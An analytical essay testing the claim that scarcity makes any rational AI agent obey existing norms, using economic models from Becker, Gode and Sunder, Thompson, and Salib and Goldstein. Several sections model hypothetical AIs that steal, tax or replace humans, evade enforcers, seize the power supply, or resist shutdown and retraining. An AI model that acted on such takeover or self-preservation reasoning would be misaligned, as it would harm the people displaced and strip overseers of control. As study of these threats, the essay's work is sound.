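# Whether scarcity makes any rational agent follow existing norms, whatever is inside it

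## What the claim says and where it comes from

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to act as people want them to. Most alignment research focuses on the system itself, for example by training a model on human judgements of its answers or looking inside it for signs of its goals. A smaller number of writers, several of them economists and lawyers, focus on the system's surroundings instead. An AI agent (a system that acts on its own in pursuit of a goal) needs computing power, electricity and money, which are scarce and which other parties also want. According to the *scarcity claim*, an agent in these conditions has a lot to lose by breaking the rules, so a rational agent will either follow existing norms and laws or end up under the control of someone who can punish or stop it.

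Some of these writers add the *black-box claim*, which is that the argument holds whatever the agent's *internals* (its goals, reasoning and mechanism) are. If this were true, people could rely on the agent's situation to make it follow existing norms without knowing its internals, and AI safety would become mainly a matter of good law and good policing.

No canonical text contains the whole argument. Its parts come from authors who mostly did not set out to defend the rest, and some of them reject the rest outright. Put together, the parts run as follows:

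1. An agent that pursues goals needs resources.
2. Resources are scarce, so the agent must make trade-offs.
3. Other agents want the same resources and will contest them.
4. Among such rivals, the cheapest course is to follow existing norms or to accept an outside enforcer.
5. Nothing in premises 1 to 4 depends on the agent's internals, so the conclusion holds for any goal-directed agent.

### The terms, in a shared laundry room

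Eight households in a block of flats share one washing machine, and on Saturday morning they all want to use it at once. They face *scarcity*, which means that an agent cannot have everything it could use, so taking one thing means giving up another. The *opportunity cost* of a choice is the value of the best alternative given up. For a tenant who would otherwise swim at nine, the opportunity cost of doing her washing then is the value of the swim. The tenants book slots on a sign-up sheet on the door. "Sign first, then wash" is a *norm*, a rule of conduct that a group expects its members to follow and backs with approval or punishment. If a tenant jumps the queue, the others leave her wet clothes on the floor and strike her name off next week's sheet. If the landlord also hires a caretaker who watches the door and can take away an offender's key, the tenants are under *external regulation*,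 which is control by an outside body that can monitor, punish or stop them.

Suppose that jumping the queue saves a tenant two hours today but loses her three hours next week, when her neighbours make her go to the launderette. Whether she jumps depends on what economists call her *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next period counts today. At 0.9, the later loss counts as 2.7 hours, which is more than the two she gains, so she waits her turn. At 0.5, it counts as only 1.5 hours, so she jumps the queue. If she moves out on Friday, she avoids the later loss altogether. When every tenant would do worse by being the only one to ignore the sheet, following it is an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by being the only one to change.

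The sheet works whether she is considerate, timid or coldly calculating, so her neighbours do not need to know why she queues. This illustrates the appeal of the black-box claim. But her patience is also one of her internals, and the calculation gave opposite results when it was set to 0.9 and to 0.5.

### Where the parts come from

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) states premise 1 as "Any agent with goals needs resources" and infers that companies run by AIs would generally obey the law even if none of the AIs cared about it. The premise is part of an older thesis called *instrumental convergence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar means, such as resources and self-preservation. The thesis may be weaker than it sounds. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined it using decision theory, the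 formal study of rational choice, and found only certain biases in how an agent would choose.

People have also drawn the opposite conclusion from premise 1. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Steve Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It needs computing power to run its algorithms and can use money to buy chess books and tutors, so it ends up breaking into computers and robbing banks. Omohundro's systems also prefer to get resources early so that they can keep others out, which is premise 3 from the taker's point of view. His robot and the law-abiding companies of Arbel and colleagues both need resources, and the disagreement is over premise 4.

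Premise 2 is the least contested. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) bases its account of software agents on it, using the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality. An agent cannot compute the best plan over all possible futures, so it settles for one that looks adequate given its time, information and means. It also has to decide how much computation, money and human attention to use in deciding, and how much risk to accept. This slightly supports premise 4, since working out a clever way to break the rules also uses resources.

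Premise 4 needs more support than that. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) defines norms as "enforceable but not absolute", and a violation may bring gains as well as sanctions. An agent benefits from breaking a norm when the gain is greater than the sanction multiplied by the chance of suffering it. Scarcity alone does not determine any of those quantities, and it can even work against compliance. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyses agents whose work stops if their resources run out, and finds that this threat changes their best policy and can set it against the interests of the people they work for. For instance, an agent that manages someone's investments will not be liable for the debts at the end.

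Institutions could make compliance worthwhile. In *Alignment as Institutional Design*, Chai (2026) follows the economist Douglass North in defining an institution as a constraint that people devise to structure their dealings with one another. A well-defined property right, for example, leaves people as greedy as before but makes theft less rewarding than trade. This is the most persuasive form of premise 4. But Chai applies the idea inside a single AI system, whose components would compete for resources under rules that make good behaviour their most rewarding strategy, and holds that robust alignment has to be a property of the system's internal organisation. An author can therefore accept the economics and still reject the claim that an agent's internals don't matter.

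An early source of the black-box claim is *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), which the economist Robin Hanson wrote after a workshop where most of the experts agreed that future robots must have the right values. He asked his readers to imagine having to emigrate. They would look for a country where they could sell their skills and where the law kept predators in check, and they would give little weight to how its people answer surveys about values. He argued that, likewise, if robots get what they want mainly by trade under a law that both sides accept, "then you shouldn't much care what exactly they want".

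The sentence is conditional. Hanson asked for robots that are "law-abiding enough" to keep the peace, and someone has to make them so. A commenter under *Prefer Law to Values* observed that engineers who can make robots value obeying the law have no reason not to give them other values too. Another feared that a single system would take all power, and thought that any law worth having must prevent this. In a follow-up, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson added that strangers need only be "similar enough to us" to use trade, contract, law and treaties, which means that they know what behaviour to expect in equilibrium and speak a language that people can translate. He also denied having said that robots' values make no difference. His position, which is much milder than premise 5, is that people worry too much about values and too little about commitments and monitoring.

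Informal discussions of alignment include a looser version of these ideas, in which alignment might result from external structures of all kinds, including incentives. People everywhere live under the same sun and draw metaphors from it that strangers can understand, so an AI that received the same raw sensory signals as a person might come to categorize the world as people do. Critics reply that an AI has a different architecture and different training. They argue that a tribe of early humans that repeated all of human evolution and history would plausibly end up with values like ours, while an AI in the same conditions might come to want something else entirely. Defenders answer that complete divergence is unlikely and that bringing an AI's values most of the way to ours would still be worthwhile. But this idea doesn't support the black-box claim, because it proposes using an agent's surroundings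 to shape what is inside it. The critics' reply also counts against the black-box claim, because if two agents can draw different lessons from the same surroundings, what is inside them matters.

Recent papers on institutions for AI mostly make a modest version of the claim. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) says that the alignment of interacting agents depends on their institutions as well as on the properties of each model, and warns that institutions that improve a group's performance do not necessarily direct the group toward good purposes. *Institutional AI* (2026) presents its governance scheme as a complement to training.

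### Norms, laws, markets and architecture

"Norms or an outside enforcer" covers several kinds of pressure. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) lists social norms, laws, markets and architecture. In the laundry room these would be the sign-up sheet, the lease, a higher price per wash on Saturdays, and a door that opens only for the tenant who booked.

They mainly distinguish between two things that people call alignment. An AI system has *direct alignment* when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, and *social alignment* when its goals are consistent with those of society, including everyone the system affects. The two differ when there are externalities, which are effects on people who never agreed to them and get no compensation. In one of their examples, a man called Mark builds a recommendation model to keep users on a social network. The model does this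 but also sharpens political polarisation, and Mark carries on, so the model has direct alignment without social alignment. The scarcity claim is about social alignment, since it is a prediction that an agent will respect other people's rules whatever its operator intended.

Existing norms apply to AI systems to some extent because they bind the people and firms that run them. For example, a civilian may not program a robot to kill someone. Korinek and Balwit reason that this is enough only if the operator complies with society's norms and the system does what the operator wants. Where either condition fails, they want society to impose norms on the AI system directly. The second condition is about the system's goals, so this way of getting good conduct still depends on what is inside the system.

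They raise two further difficulties for premise 4. First, informal norms work best on human beings in communities. They affect corporations and governments only through the people who work there, which is why we rely so heavily on formal law to constrain these institutions. How informal norms would affect an AI agent with no such people inside it is an open question. Second, existing norms can fail to prevent harm even when an agent follows all of them. When surveillance took a great deal of labour, governments reserved it for a few important targets, so a law against mass surveillance would have been redundant. AI has greatly reduced the labour required, and the old rules no longer cover the harm.

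Korinek and Balwit also say that an agent's goals and environment together determine what it does, except when it ranks two options equally. Premise 5 of the black-box claim would therefore require an environment so constraining that differences in goals don't affect whether the agent keeps the rules.

### Stronger and weaker versions

The claim comes in several strengths, and evidence against one version may not refute another. One version covers any agent, so a single clear counterexample refutes it. Some defenders claim only that it holds for most agents, on the ground that even an AI devoted to making paperclips would do better by trade than by theft if the law let it own property. This weaker version can survive a counterexample, but it needs some way of counting possible agents. It is also less reassuring, since one exception with enough power could do great harm.

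The claim that agents will follow existing norms is much stronger than the claim that they will follow some norms. The tenants could have settled on a rota, an auction or the rule that the biggest household goes first, and each might be an equilibrium. Agents that arrive in large numbers may likewise settle on their own rules. *Institutional AI* warns that agents which look aligned in isolation can converge on collusion through communication and repeated dealings. Collusion can have norms too. Members of a price-fixing cartel expect one another to hold the price, and they punish those who cut it. A population of such agents would be following norms, but not the existing ones, so it would support only the weaker claim and refute the stronger one.

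Adopting a norm differs from complying with it because an enforcer leaves no better option. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) separates behaviour that conforms to law from an agent's seeing itself as bound by a duty. It considers an AI that has all the world's financial information and all its laws, and the goal of making the most profit legally. Such an AI would probably produce a stream of novel hacks, some of them beyond human understanding, and the paper concludes that an approach based on sanctions will fail in that case. It leaves open whether anyone can build agents that do take the law as their own. Because adoption depends on an agent's internals, the black-box claim can establish at most that agents will comply, and only while complying is their best option.

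### What would count as failure

The phrase "norms or external regulation" can be read so broadly that no observation could count against the claim. An agent that obeys has followed norms, and one that disobeys and is stopped has come under external regulation. If it disobeys and nobody stops it, a defender can still say that enforcement has not happened yet, or that an agent that took such a risk was never rational.

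The scarcity claim fails where an agent makes a lasting gain by breaking existing norms and no effective enforcer prevents it. The agent gains if breaking the norms gets it further towards its own goal than complying would have. The gain is lasting if no later punishment, lost trade or retaliation wipes it out over the period the agent cares about. An enforcer is effective if it can notice the breach and respond with a *credible sanction*, a punishment that the punisher would find worth carrying out once the offence has happened. The sanction must also be heavy enough to leave the agent worse off than if it had complied. A regulator that has legal powers but cannot detect breaches is not an effective enforcer, and neither is one that the agent has captured or replaced.

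By this test, a tenant who copies the caretaker's key and does laundry at three in the morning for years without being caught counts against the claim, while a queue-jumper who loses next week's slot does not. Some people do get away with theft, so the claim is doubtful as a statement about any rational agent, even before considering AI. It is harder to say how often, and on what scale, AI agents could make such gains.

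## Budget limits: what they settle whoever is choosing

A well-known result in economics seems to support the black-box claim. In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), Gary Becker argued that when the price of a good rises, people on average buy less of it, even if they choose at random or from habit. Economists usually derive this regularity, called the *law of demand*, by assuming that each buyer picks the best combination of goods she can afford, but Becker derived it from the limit on what she can spend.

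### Buying at random

Suppose a buyer has an income of 100 and divides it between coffee, at 5 a bag, and everything else. She has no preferences. She picks a share of her income at random, with every share from 0 to 1 equally likely, spends it on coffee and spends the rest on other things. If her income is *I*, the price is *p* and the share is *a*, she buys *aI/p* bags. The average of *a* is one half, so for a large crowd of such buyers

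mean purchase = *I* / (2*p*).

At a price of 5, the average purchase is 100/10, or 10 bags. If the price rises to 10, the average falls to 100/20, or 5 bags, even though none of the buyers has decided to economise. It falls because it lies in the middle of the range of possible purchases, and the most that anyone can buy has dropped from 20 bags to 10.

Average coffee purchases fall partly because buyers are now poorer, since 100 no longer buys as much. But they would fall even without this effect. Suppose everyone's income rises to 150, just enough to buy the old average basket (10 bags of coffee, plus 50 spent on other things) at the new price. The formula now gives 150/20, or 7.5 bags, which is still fewer than 10.

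Becker's other kind of buyer acts out of habit and tries to buy whatever she bought last time, as Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer explain in *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (2013). If she used to buy 16 bags, she now has to buy fewer, because at the new price an income of 100 buys only 10. A neighbour who used to buy 4 bags can still do so by cutting back on other things. The average number of bags bought therefore falls again.

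The shares don't have to be equally likely. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, showed that if the average share is *m*, the mean purchase is *mI/p*, which falls as the price rises for any *m* between 0 and 1. If buyers spend an average of 20 per cent of their income on coffee, for example, they buy an average of 4 bags each at the old price and 2 at the new one. Peck also pointed out that these averages match the purchases of a single rational buyer with a textbook utility function, so someone who saw only the averages could not tell whether the buyers were optimising or choosing at random.

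This result gives a defender of the black-box claim less than it seems to, because it holds only under a condition. In an earlier paper, *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior* (2004), Peck specified that the distribution of shares must not itself change with prices or income. Buyers who take a high price as a sign of quality could break this condition. With an income of 100, they might spend 30 per cent of it on coffee when a bag costs 5 and 80 per cent when a bag costs 10, so they would go from 6 bags to 8 and stay within their budgets. For every possible buyer, the budget settles the maximum, which is 20 bags at the lower price and 10 at the higher. The fall in the average also depends on how the buyers choose, which is a fact about their internals, although a fairly undemanding one.

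### Who changes the price?

Israel Kirzner, an economist of the Austrian school, replied to Becker in the same journal a few months later. His main objection was that Becker's buyers respond to a price that somebody else has set. Suppose coffee costs 5 and the random buyers ask for 10 bags each on average, but the shops have only 6 bags per buyer. Buyers who choose at random won't offer more to make sure of getting a bag, and shopkeepers who set prices at random won't raise them in response to empty shelves. So the shortage persists until someone sees an opportunity in it and acts on purpose. Langlois (2009) makes a similar objection in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, arguing that Becker had not eliminated rationality, because his argument still needs firms that notice changes and respond to them sensibly.

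Kirzner also thought economists would throw away evidence if they ignored people's purposes. According to Liberty Matters' *Austrian versus Chicago Formalism* (2018), he wrote that if molecules acted purposefully, "no physicist would dare ignore the information" this provided.

Becker published a short answer in February 1963. According to the editors of Kirzner's *The Economic Point of View* (2009), which reprints the whole exchange, his position was that a change in relative prices forces even irrational buyers to alter their behaviour, because it changes their opportunities. That is true, but it concerns what happens after the price has changed. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer say Becker's answer does not acknowledge Kirzner's difficulty. They suspect he tacitly relied on an old fiction of economic theory, an auctioneer who calls out prices until supply equals demand. Kirzner published a rejoinder,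 and the debate ended with neither man persuaded.

As *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) explains, Becker argued that firms can't make losses forever, so a low price drives some out of business and a high price allows more to survive. Supply therefore rises with the price even if no firm tries to maximise its profit. This argument explains how much firms produce at a given price, but it doesn't answer Kirzner's question.

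His objection applies to norms as well as prices. Even if most agents choose blindly, someone has to notice that a rule is failing and do something about it. So even on Becker's account, it would be risky to assume that no agent's internals matter.

### Traders that name random prices

Thirty years later, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder (1993) ran an experiment that seemed to answer Kirzner. They replaced human traders with "zero-intelligence" programs that proposed prices at random, so nobody in the market was setting prices on purpose.

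Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, describes a course on program trading that he taught at Carnegie Mellon University in 1989. His students, most of them studying for an MBA, practised in a computerised market with six buyers and six sellers. Each seller knew what each unit would cost her (say, 34 dollars for the first and 46 for the second) but not the other sellers' costs, and buyers knew only their own valuations. The market was a *double auction*, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid and an ask meet. Supply and demand crossed at a price between 82 and 86 dollars. The students did not know this, but their prices quickly settled in the low eighties.

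Sunder then had the students write programs to trade for them. The programs had little in common with one another or with the way the students traded by hand. Prices started near 100 dollars and were more volatile than before, but soon settled in the same range. The students wanted to compete against a program written by their teacher, so he and Gode wrote one and ran a market with twelve copies of it.

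Gode and Sunder's program was one line long. A seller asked for a random price between her cost and 200 dollars, and a buyer bid a random amount between zero and her valuation. The program had no memory and learned nothing, and its only restriction was that it could not propose a trade at a loss. Economists measure the *efficiency* of a market as the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders obtain. Efficiency was about 99 per cent for both the students and the random programs. Gode and Sunder assumed they had made a mistake and spent months looking for a bug.

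Gode and Sunder also tested programs without the restriction, so that traders could pay more than a good was worth to them or sell it for less than it cost. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, reports that efficiency was low in these tests and that prices were extremely volatile and did not converge. Gode and Sunder called the restriction a budget constraint and treated it as part of market discipline, since a trader who made losses could not settle her accounts. They concluded that efficiency came largely from the structure of the auction, "independent of traders' motivation, intelligence, or learning". If they are right, the efficiency of a whole market can largely be explained without knowing what is inside its traders.

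An example from Tubaro shows that the no-loss rule can't be the whole explanation. Five buyers value a good at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The total gain is largest when the three buyers who value the good most trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs, which yields 24 − 9 = 15. But the rule also allows the buyer at 10 to trade with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on. Each of those five trades gains 1, so the total is 5, a third of the maximum. The auction makes this unlikely because the highest bid and the lowest ask take priority, and the buyers who value the good most tend to bid highest.

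Sunder has calculated how much these rules contribute in the worst case. If resources go to traders at random, without a price system, efficiency can approach zero. When buyers have to honour their bids and the highest bid wins, expected efficiency is at least 75 per cent. Letting sellers post asks as well raises the minimum to 81 per cent.

Honouring a bid is a norm, however, and Gode and Sunder wrote the software so that the programs couldn't break it. None of them could agree a price, take the goods and not pay. So the experiment can't show whether agents in a market would come to keep their word.

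In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, the economists Steven Gjerstad and Jason Shachat object to the result on other grounds, first disputing that the prices converged. Within a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with the random programs, 1.70 with human traders, and 1.74 with a program that used past bids and asks to learn which offers were likely to succeed. Gode and Sunder had said prices converged because they tended to approach the predicted level towards the end of each period, but the wild swings began again in the next one. Gjerstad and Shachat ask whether anyone would call a wheat price settled if a contract sold for 624 dollars just after the market opened, 371 dollars ten minutes later, and then 736 dollars.

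Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the no-loss rule is a budget constraint. A buyer's budget is the money she has brought with her. If she values a good at 10 and has 50, she can bid 50. To stop her from bidding more than 10, the market's organisers would have to find out her valuation and how much money she has, then confiscate the extra 40. No market does that, so the refusal to overpay has to come from the trader herself. They conclude that Gode and Sunder had in effect programmed their traders to be rational, in the minimal sense of never accepting a trade that leaves them worse off.

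Sunder partly grants this. He writes that he and Gode assumed that traders "have the judgment to avoid losses", though he considers this condition so weak that it barely differs from the market's own rules on settling accounts. The condition is weak, but the critics seem to be right, because the market stopped working well when Gode and Sunder removed it. The experiment supports the narrower but still remarkable conclusion that traders need very little rationality for a double auction to be efficient.

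Sunder also reports that efficiency declines when several markets are linked and traders can hold stocks between them. Tubaro cites work by Brewer, Huang, Nelson and Plott (2002) on situations in which human traders do better than random programs. Gjerstad and Shachat point out that Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter had proved a more general theorem in 1975. Under that theorem, agents who propose trades at random, but never to their own disadvantage, will reach a point where nobody can gain without someone else losing. But the theorem assumes no externalities, and many norms exist to prevent trades that profit both parties while harming others, such as a sale of stolen goods or a deal that poisons a river.

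### From budgets to norms

Becker's result is about averages, and individual buyers can behave differently. Peck simulated buyers with an income of 100 who chose at random. Average purchases were 42.6 units at a price of 1, 22.7 at a price of 2 and 14.5 at a price of 4, as the law of demand predicts. But of the 14 buyers whose choices he lists, 8 bought more at a higher price at least once. When he adjusted incomes so that higher prices did not make buyers poorer, even the average of ten buyers moved opposite to the law's prediction, and he needed a group of fifty to get the predicted result. The buyers must also choose independently. If they all copied one buyer's random choices, the average would be as erratic as that buyer's purchases.

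A coffee merchant can ignore such exceptions, but a powerful agent that breaks the rules is another matter.

A more serious problem is that most sanctions are not budget limits. Marcus Shera, writing for Econlib in 2023, illustrates this with a mugger who stops a pedestrian carrying five dollars. The pedestrian can open his wallet or keep walking. The mugger would rather not shoot, but will if that is the only way to get the money. A rational pedestrian foresees this and opens his wallet. A pedestrian who decides by tossing a coin opens it half the time, just as he would without the mugger, because the threat leaves both options available. Shera concludes that Becker's argument works only for constraints that directly change what an agent can choose.

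The neighbours in the laundry room are in the same position as the mugger. A tenant who tosses a coin to decide whether to jump the queue will jump it half the time, however severely they punish her afterwards. A door that opens only for the tenant who booked will stop her every time, and so will the caretaker if he takes away her key. Barriers and confiscation can work on an agent whose internals are unknown, if it can't get round them, but deterrence works only on an agent that foresees the punishment and cares about it. Premise 4 relies mostly on deterrence, because the course with the smallest losses can attract only an agent that compares losses.

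Becker's argument also assumes that property is enforced. An income of 100 limits a buyer to 10 bags of coffee at a price of 10 only if she can't leave without paying. Suppose a shop leaves 40 bags unguarded, and a customer takes a random number of them, with every number from 0 to 40 equally likely. She will take 20 on average whether the price is 5 or 10, so the law of demand no longer holds. *Of Microfoundations* argues more generally that budgets are "institutional facts about the social organization of capitalism", and that different institutions would produce a different economics. A defender of the scarcity claim therefore can't use budgets to explain why agents respect property, because budgets exist only where someone already enforces it.

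Some limits don't depend on property. A robot with 100 units of charge in its battery can't use 101, whether or not there are any police. Suppose it divides its charge at random between paid work and theft, and each theft uses 5 units. By Becker's formula, it will commit 10 thefts per charge on average. If the shops fit better locks, so that each theft uses 10 units, the average falls to 5. This holds whatever the robot's reasons for stealing, as long as the locks don't change how it divides its charge. But the thefts never fall to zero, and a robot determined to steal can still commit 10 by spending the whole battery on theft. Whether it would want to do that depends on what it could get by trading instead.

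## Models of trade, theft and punishment

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) compares theft with trade for an agent much more powerful than a robot with a battery. The agent is a superintelligent AI, far more capable than any human, that aims to make as many paperclips as possible and gives no weight to human welfare. Paperclips require zinc, which people own, so the AI must either buy it or steal it.

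Thompson expects such an AI to economise whatever its final goal is, because any resources it saves can go toward that goal. If people can punish theft, trade uses the fewest resources, so "even a misaligned ASI [artificial superintelligence] will follow the law". This is very close to the scarcity claim and the black-box claim combined. But Thompson then removes people's advantages one at a time, and the AI mostly stops following the law.

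### Four encounters over zinc

Thompson begins with a government that can punish the AI. The AI moves first. If it buys the zinc, it gets a payoff of *E*. If it steals the zinc and people do nothing, it gets *S*, its highest payoff. If they take the zinc back and punish the AI, for example with a fine or a cap on its electricity, it gets −*P*, its lowest.

The threat of punishment is credible only when people would lose less by punishing a theft than they lose from the theft itself. Suppose they lose 10 from a theft and would lose 4 by punishing it. They will punish a theft, and the AI foresees this, so it buys the zinc. If they would lose 15 by punishing the AI, they would not punish the theft, so the AI would steal.

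Small thefts can therefore go unpunished. If people lose 3 from a theft but would lose 4 by punishing it, they don't punish it. Thompson accepts this, since societies also tolerate some crime when stopping all of it would take too many resources. His model also assumes that people notice every theft. If they notice a theft only with probability *q*, the AI buys only if *E* is at least (1 − *q*)*S* − *qP*. With *S* = 10, *E* = 4 and *P* = 5, people must notice at least 40 per cent of thefts for the AI to buy.

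Now suppose the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. The encounter repeats every period, and people can move part of their zinc production to a rival's area. The AI can now also take some zinc but leave enough that people stay, which Thompson calls skimming. Skimming brings it *T* per period. If it takes everything, it gets *S* once, but people then leave for good and it gets only *s* in each later period. Thompson assumes that buying zinc brings it less than *s*.

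If the AI's discount factor is δ, skimming is at least as good as stealing when

*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

If *S* = 10, *T* = 6 and *s* = 2, the threshold is 4/8, or 0.5. By stealing, the AI gains 4 today and loses 4 in every later period. At a discount factor of 0.5, those later losses count as 2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on, for a total of 4, so the AI breaks even. It skims if it is more patient than this and steals if it is less patient.

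The threat to leave depends on the rival taking less. Thompson suggests that the rival might need less zinc, be more benevolent or have a comparative advantage in stealing. The first two reasons concern the rival's goals, so people would have to know something about its internals before they moved.

If Thompson's AI has no rivals, people are trapped and it can tax them, taking some of their zinc but leaving enough that they keep producing. If it takes everything, they lose their reason to produce, and its later takings fall to *s*. The payoffs rank as before, so with the same numbers the AI taxes if its discount factor is at least 0.5. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting hold on a territory has an "encompassing interest" in what it produces. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.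 He also applies the argument to slavery, saying that a patient owner would feed, treat and educate its slaves if that raised their output.

In the remaining case the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. But people move first, and they can choose to produce only enough zinc for themselves. The AI then does better by ignoring them, for a payoff of *I*, than by stealing the little they have. It may do better still by paying in advance for zinc they make afterwards. It will do this if its discount factor over the delay is at least *I*/*E*, which is 0.75 if ignoring people is worth 6 to it and a purchase is worth 8. Thompson adapted this case from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in late precolonial west central Africa.

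Thompson's payoffs don't support his claim that this is the bleakest of his cases, with people worse off than under a single dominant AI. When the AI pays in advance, people get their best possible result, whereas a dominant AI taxes them forever. This is because he lets people withhold their output when the AI has one chance, but gives them no moves under a dominant AI. If they could also withhold output from the dominant AI, they might get better terms. If an AI with one chance could force people to work, it might not need to pay them.

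| Situation | AI's payoffs, highest first | Condition | If the condition holds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government can punish | *S* > *E* > −*P* | Punishing costs people less than the theft | AI buys zinc | AI steals |
| Rival AIs | *S* > *T* > *s* > *E* | δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*) | AI skims every period | AI steals and people move production away |
| Single dominant AI | *S* > *T* > *s* > *E* | δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*) | AI taxes every period | AI steals every period |
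| One encounter | *S* > *E* > *I* > *s* | δ ≥ *I*/*E* | AI pays in advance | AI ignores people, who live at subsistence |

The AI obeys existing property law only when people can credibly punish it. It never trades when it has rivals or rules alone, however patient it is, because taking a moderate amount always leaves it better off than buying. In the single encounter, it may pay for zinc, but only zinc that doesn't exist yet, because it would steal any surplus that people had already produced.

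Restraint is therefore different from following existing norms. A tenant whom neither the neighbours nor the caretaker can stop might take only every third slot in the laundry room, because if he took them all his neighbours would stop paying for repairs to the machine. He shows restraint without following the sign-up sheet. Likewise, an AI that skims or taxes keeps taking other people's property and nobody can stop it, so it counts against the scarcity claim.

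Thompson adds that a dominant AI might commit to a fixed tax rate or a cap on its share, as some human rulers have done, to encourage people to produce more. This would be a kind of norm, but the AI would create it to raise its own revenue, and nobody else could enforce it.

### If the AI can do without people

In all four cases, people go on producing the zinc. The AI can buy it, take some or all of it, or leave them alone. It cannot remove the people, use their land and energy itself, and run the mines with its own machines.

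Suppose we add that option to the case of the dominant AI. Replacing people costs it 20 once, and its machines then bring it 9 per period, compared with 6 from taxing people. The total values, with later payoffs discounted, are:

| Discount factor | Steal | Tax | Replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.9 | 8.6 | −7.1 |
| 0.7 | 14.7 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 60 | 70 |

The AI steals if its discount factor is below 0.5, taxes if it is between 0.5 and 0.85, and replaces people if it is above 0.85. Patience protected people in Thompson's model, but here a very patient AI is the most dangerous, because it will give up a lot now for a slightly higher income forever. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. If the AI can replace people, it doesn't have to be impatient. This result depends on the numbers.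 If the machines brought in less than 6 per period, the AI would never replace anyone.

Thompson replies that people would still have a *comparative advantage* in some work, meaning they could do it at a lower opportunity cost than the AI, even if the AI were better at it. An AI might mine zinc more efficiently than people but have a far more valuable use for its processing power, such as designing nanomachines.

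Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein develop this argument more carefully in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who bills 1,000 dollars an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her 500 dollars in lost fees. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour but charges 300 dollars, so Alice hires her. Unlike Alice, an AI can copy itself, but each copy needs chips and electricity that could be used for something else. If the AI is short of chips, it may gain by leaving some work to people, who don't need advanced chips to live. If it is short of energy, the argument fails, because people need energy too. Salib and Goldstein say such an AI would have a strong incentive to take over the power supply and let humans "starve in the dark".

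Thompson's reply also takes property for granted. Alice hires Betty partly because she can't seize Betty's office and put it to better use. Suppose the land and energy that support one miner could instead support a machine that digs ten times as much. The AI could get at most the miner's whole output by trading with him or taxing him, but ten times that by taking his land and energy. Comparative advantage shows that the AI can gain from dealing with people who keep their resources, but not that it gains more this way than by taking those resources.

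People may do badly even if they stay useful. In the bargaining model of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), an AI with strong bargaining power and no concern for people can push them below their baseline payoff even when it depends on them completely.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop, if the deal costs little enough to define and enforce. If its factories do 1,000 worth of damage and a cleaner process would cost it 100, any payment between those amounts would leave both sides better off. He points out that people would be willing to pay more to prevent greater harm.

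But people who are willing to pay may have nothing the AI wants. If the AI is self-sufficient, everything they can offer might be worth only 20 to it, and then no deal is possible. If they own something it values, such as land, the AI could take it. And if nobody can punish the AI, it could accept the payment and keep polluting, or threaten new pollution to get another payment. Bribery works best when the AI has to keep its agreements, which is also when people need bribery least.

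### Giving AIs something to lose

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, doubt that the threat of punishment is enough to deter even weaker AIs. If an AI's goals conflict with ours, we will want to switch it off, retrain it or control it completely, and it will expect us to try. A court can't threaten it with anything worse, so a legal penalty adds no deterrent. This is a serious problem for premise 4, because an agent with nothing to lose has no reason to follow existing norms, however scarce its resources are.

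Salib and Goldstein are concerned with AIs of moderate power, which could escape human control but would find a war costly. In their model each side can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

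A side that attacks gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other ignores it, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have preferred peace. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. The numbers are illustrative, but their ranking follows from assuming that the winner can use the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, and that attackers have an advantage over defenders.

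Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better. In the model in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), people do better by trusting a cooperative AI than by striking first. But conflict is the only equilibrium in that model if the AI expects to get at least as much from confrontation as from cooperation.

A legal right against being switched off might help, but only if there is enough to divide between the AI and humans. Suppose that humans exploit an obedient AI instead of destroying it, and that the law makes them leave it some of the proceeds. The AI must get more than 1,000, or it would rather fight. Humans must keep more than 3,000, or they would rather leave it alone. Both conditions can be met only if the total is more than 4,000. With 5,000, for example, the AI could get 1,500 and humans 3,500,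 but no division of 3,999 would work. The AI might also doubt that humans would honour a right that only makes them worse off.

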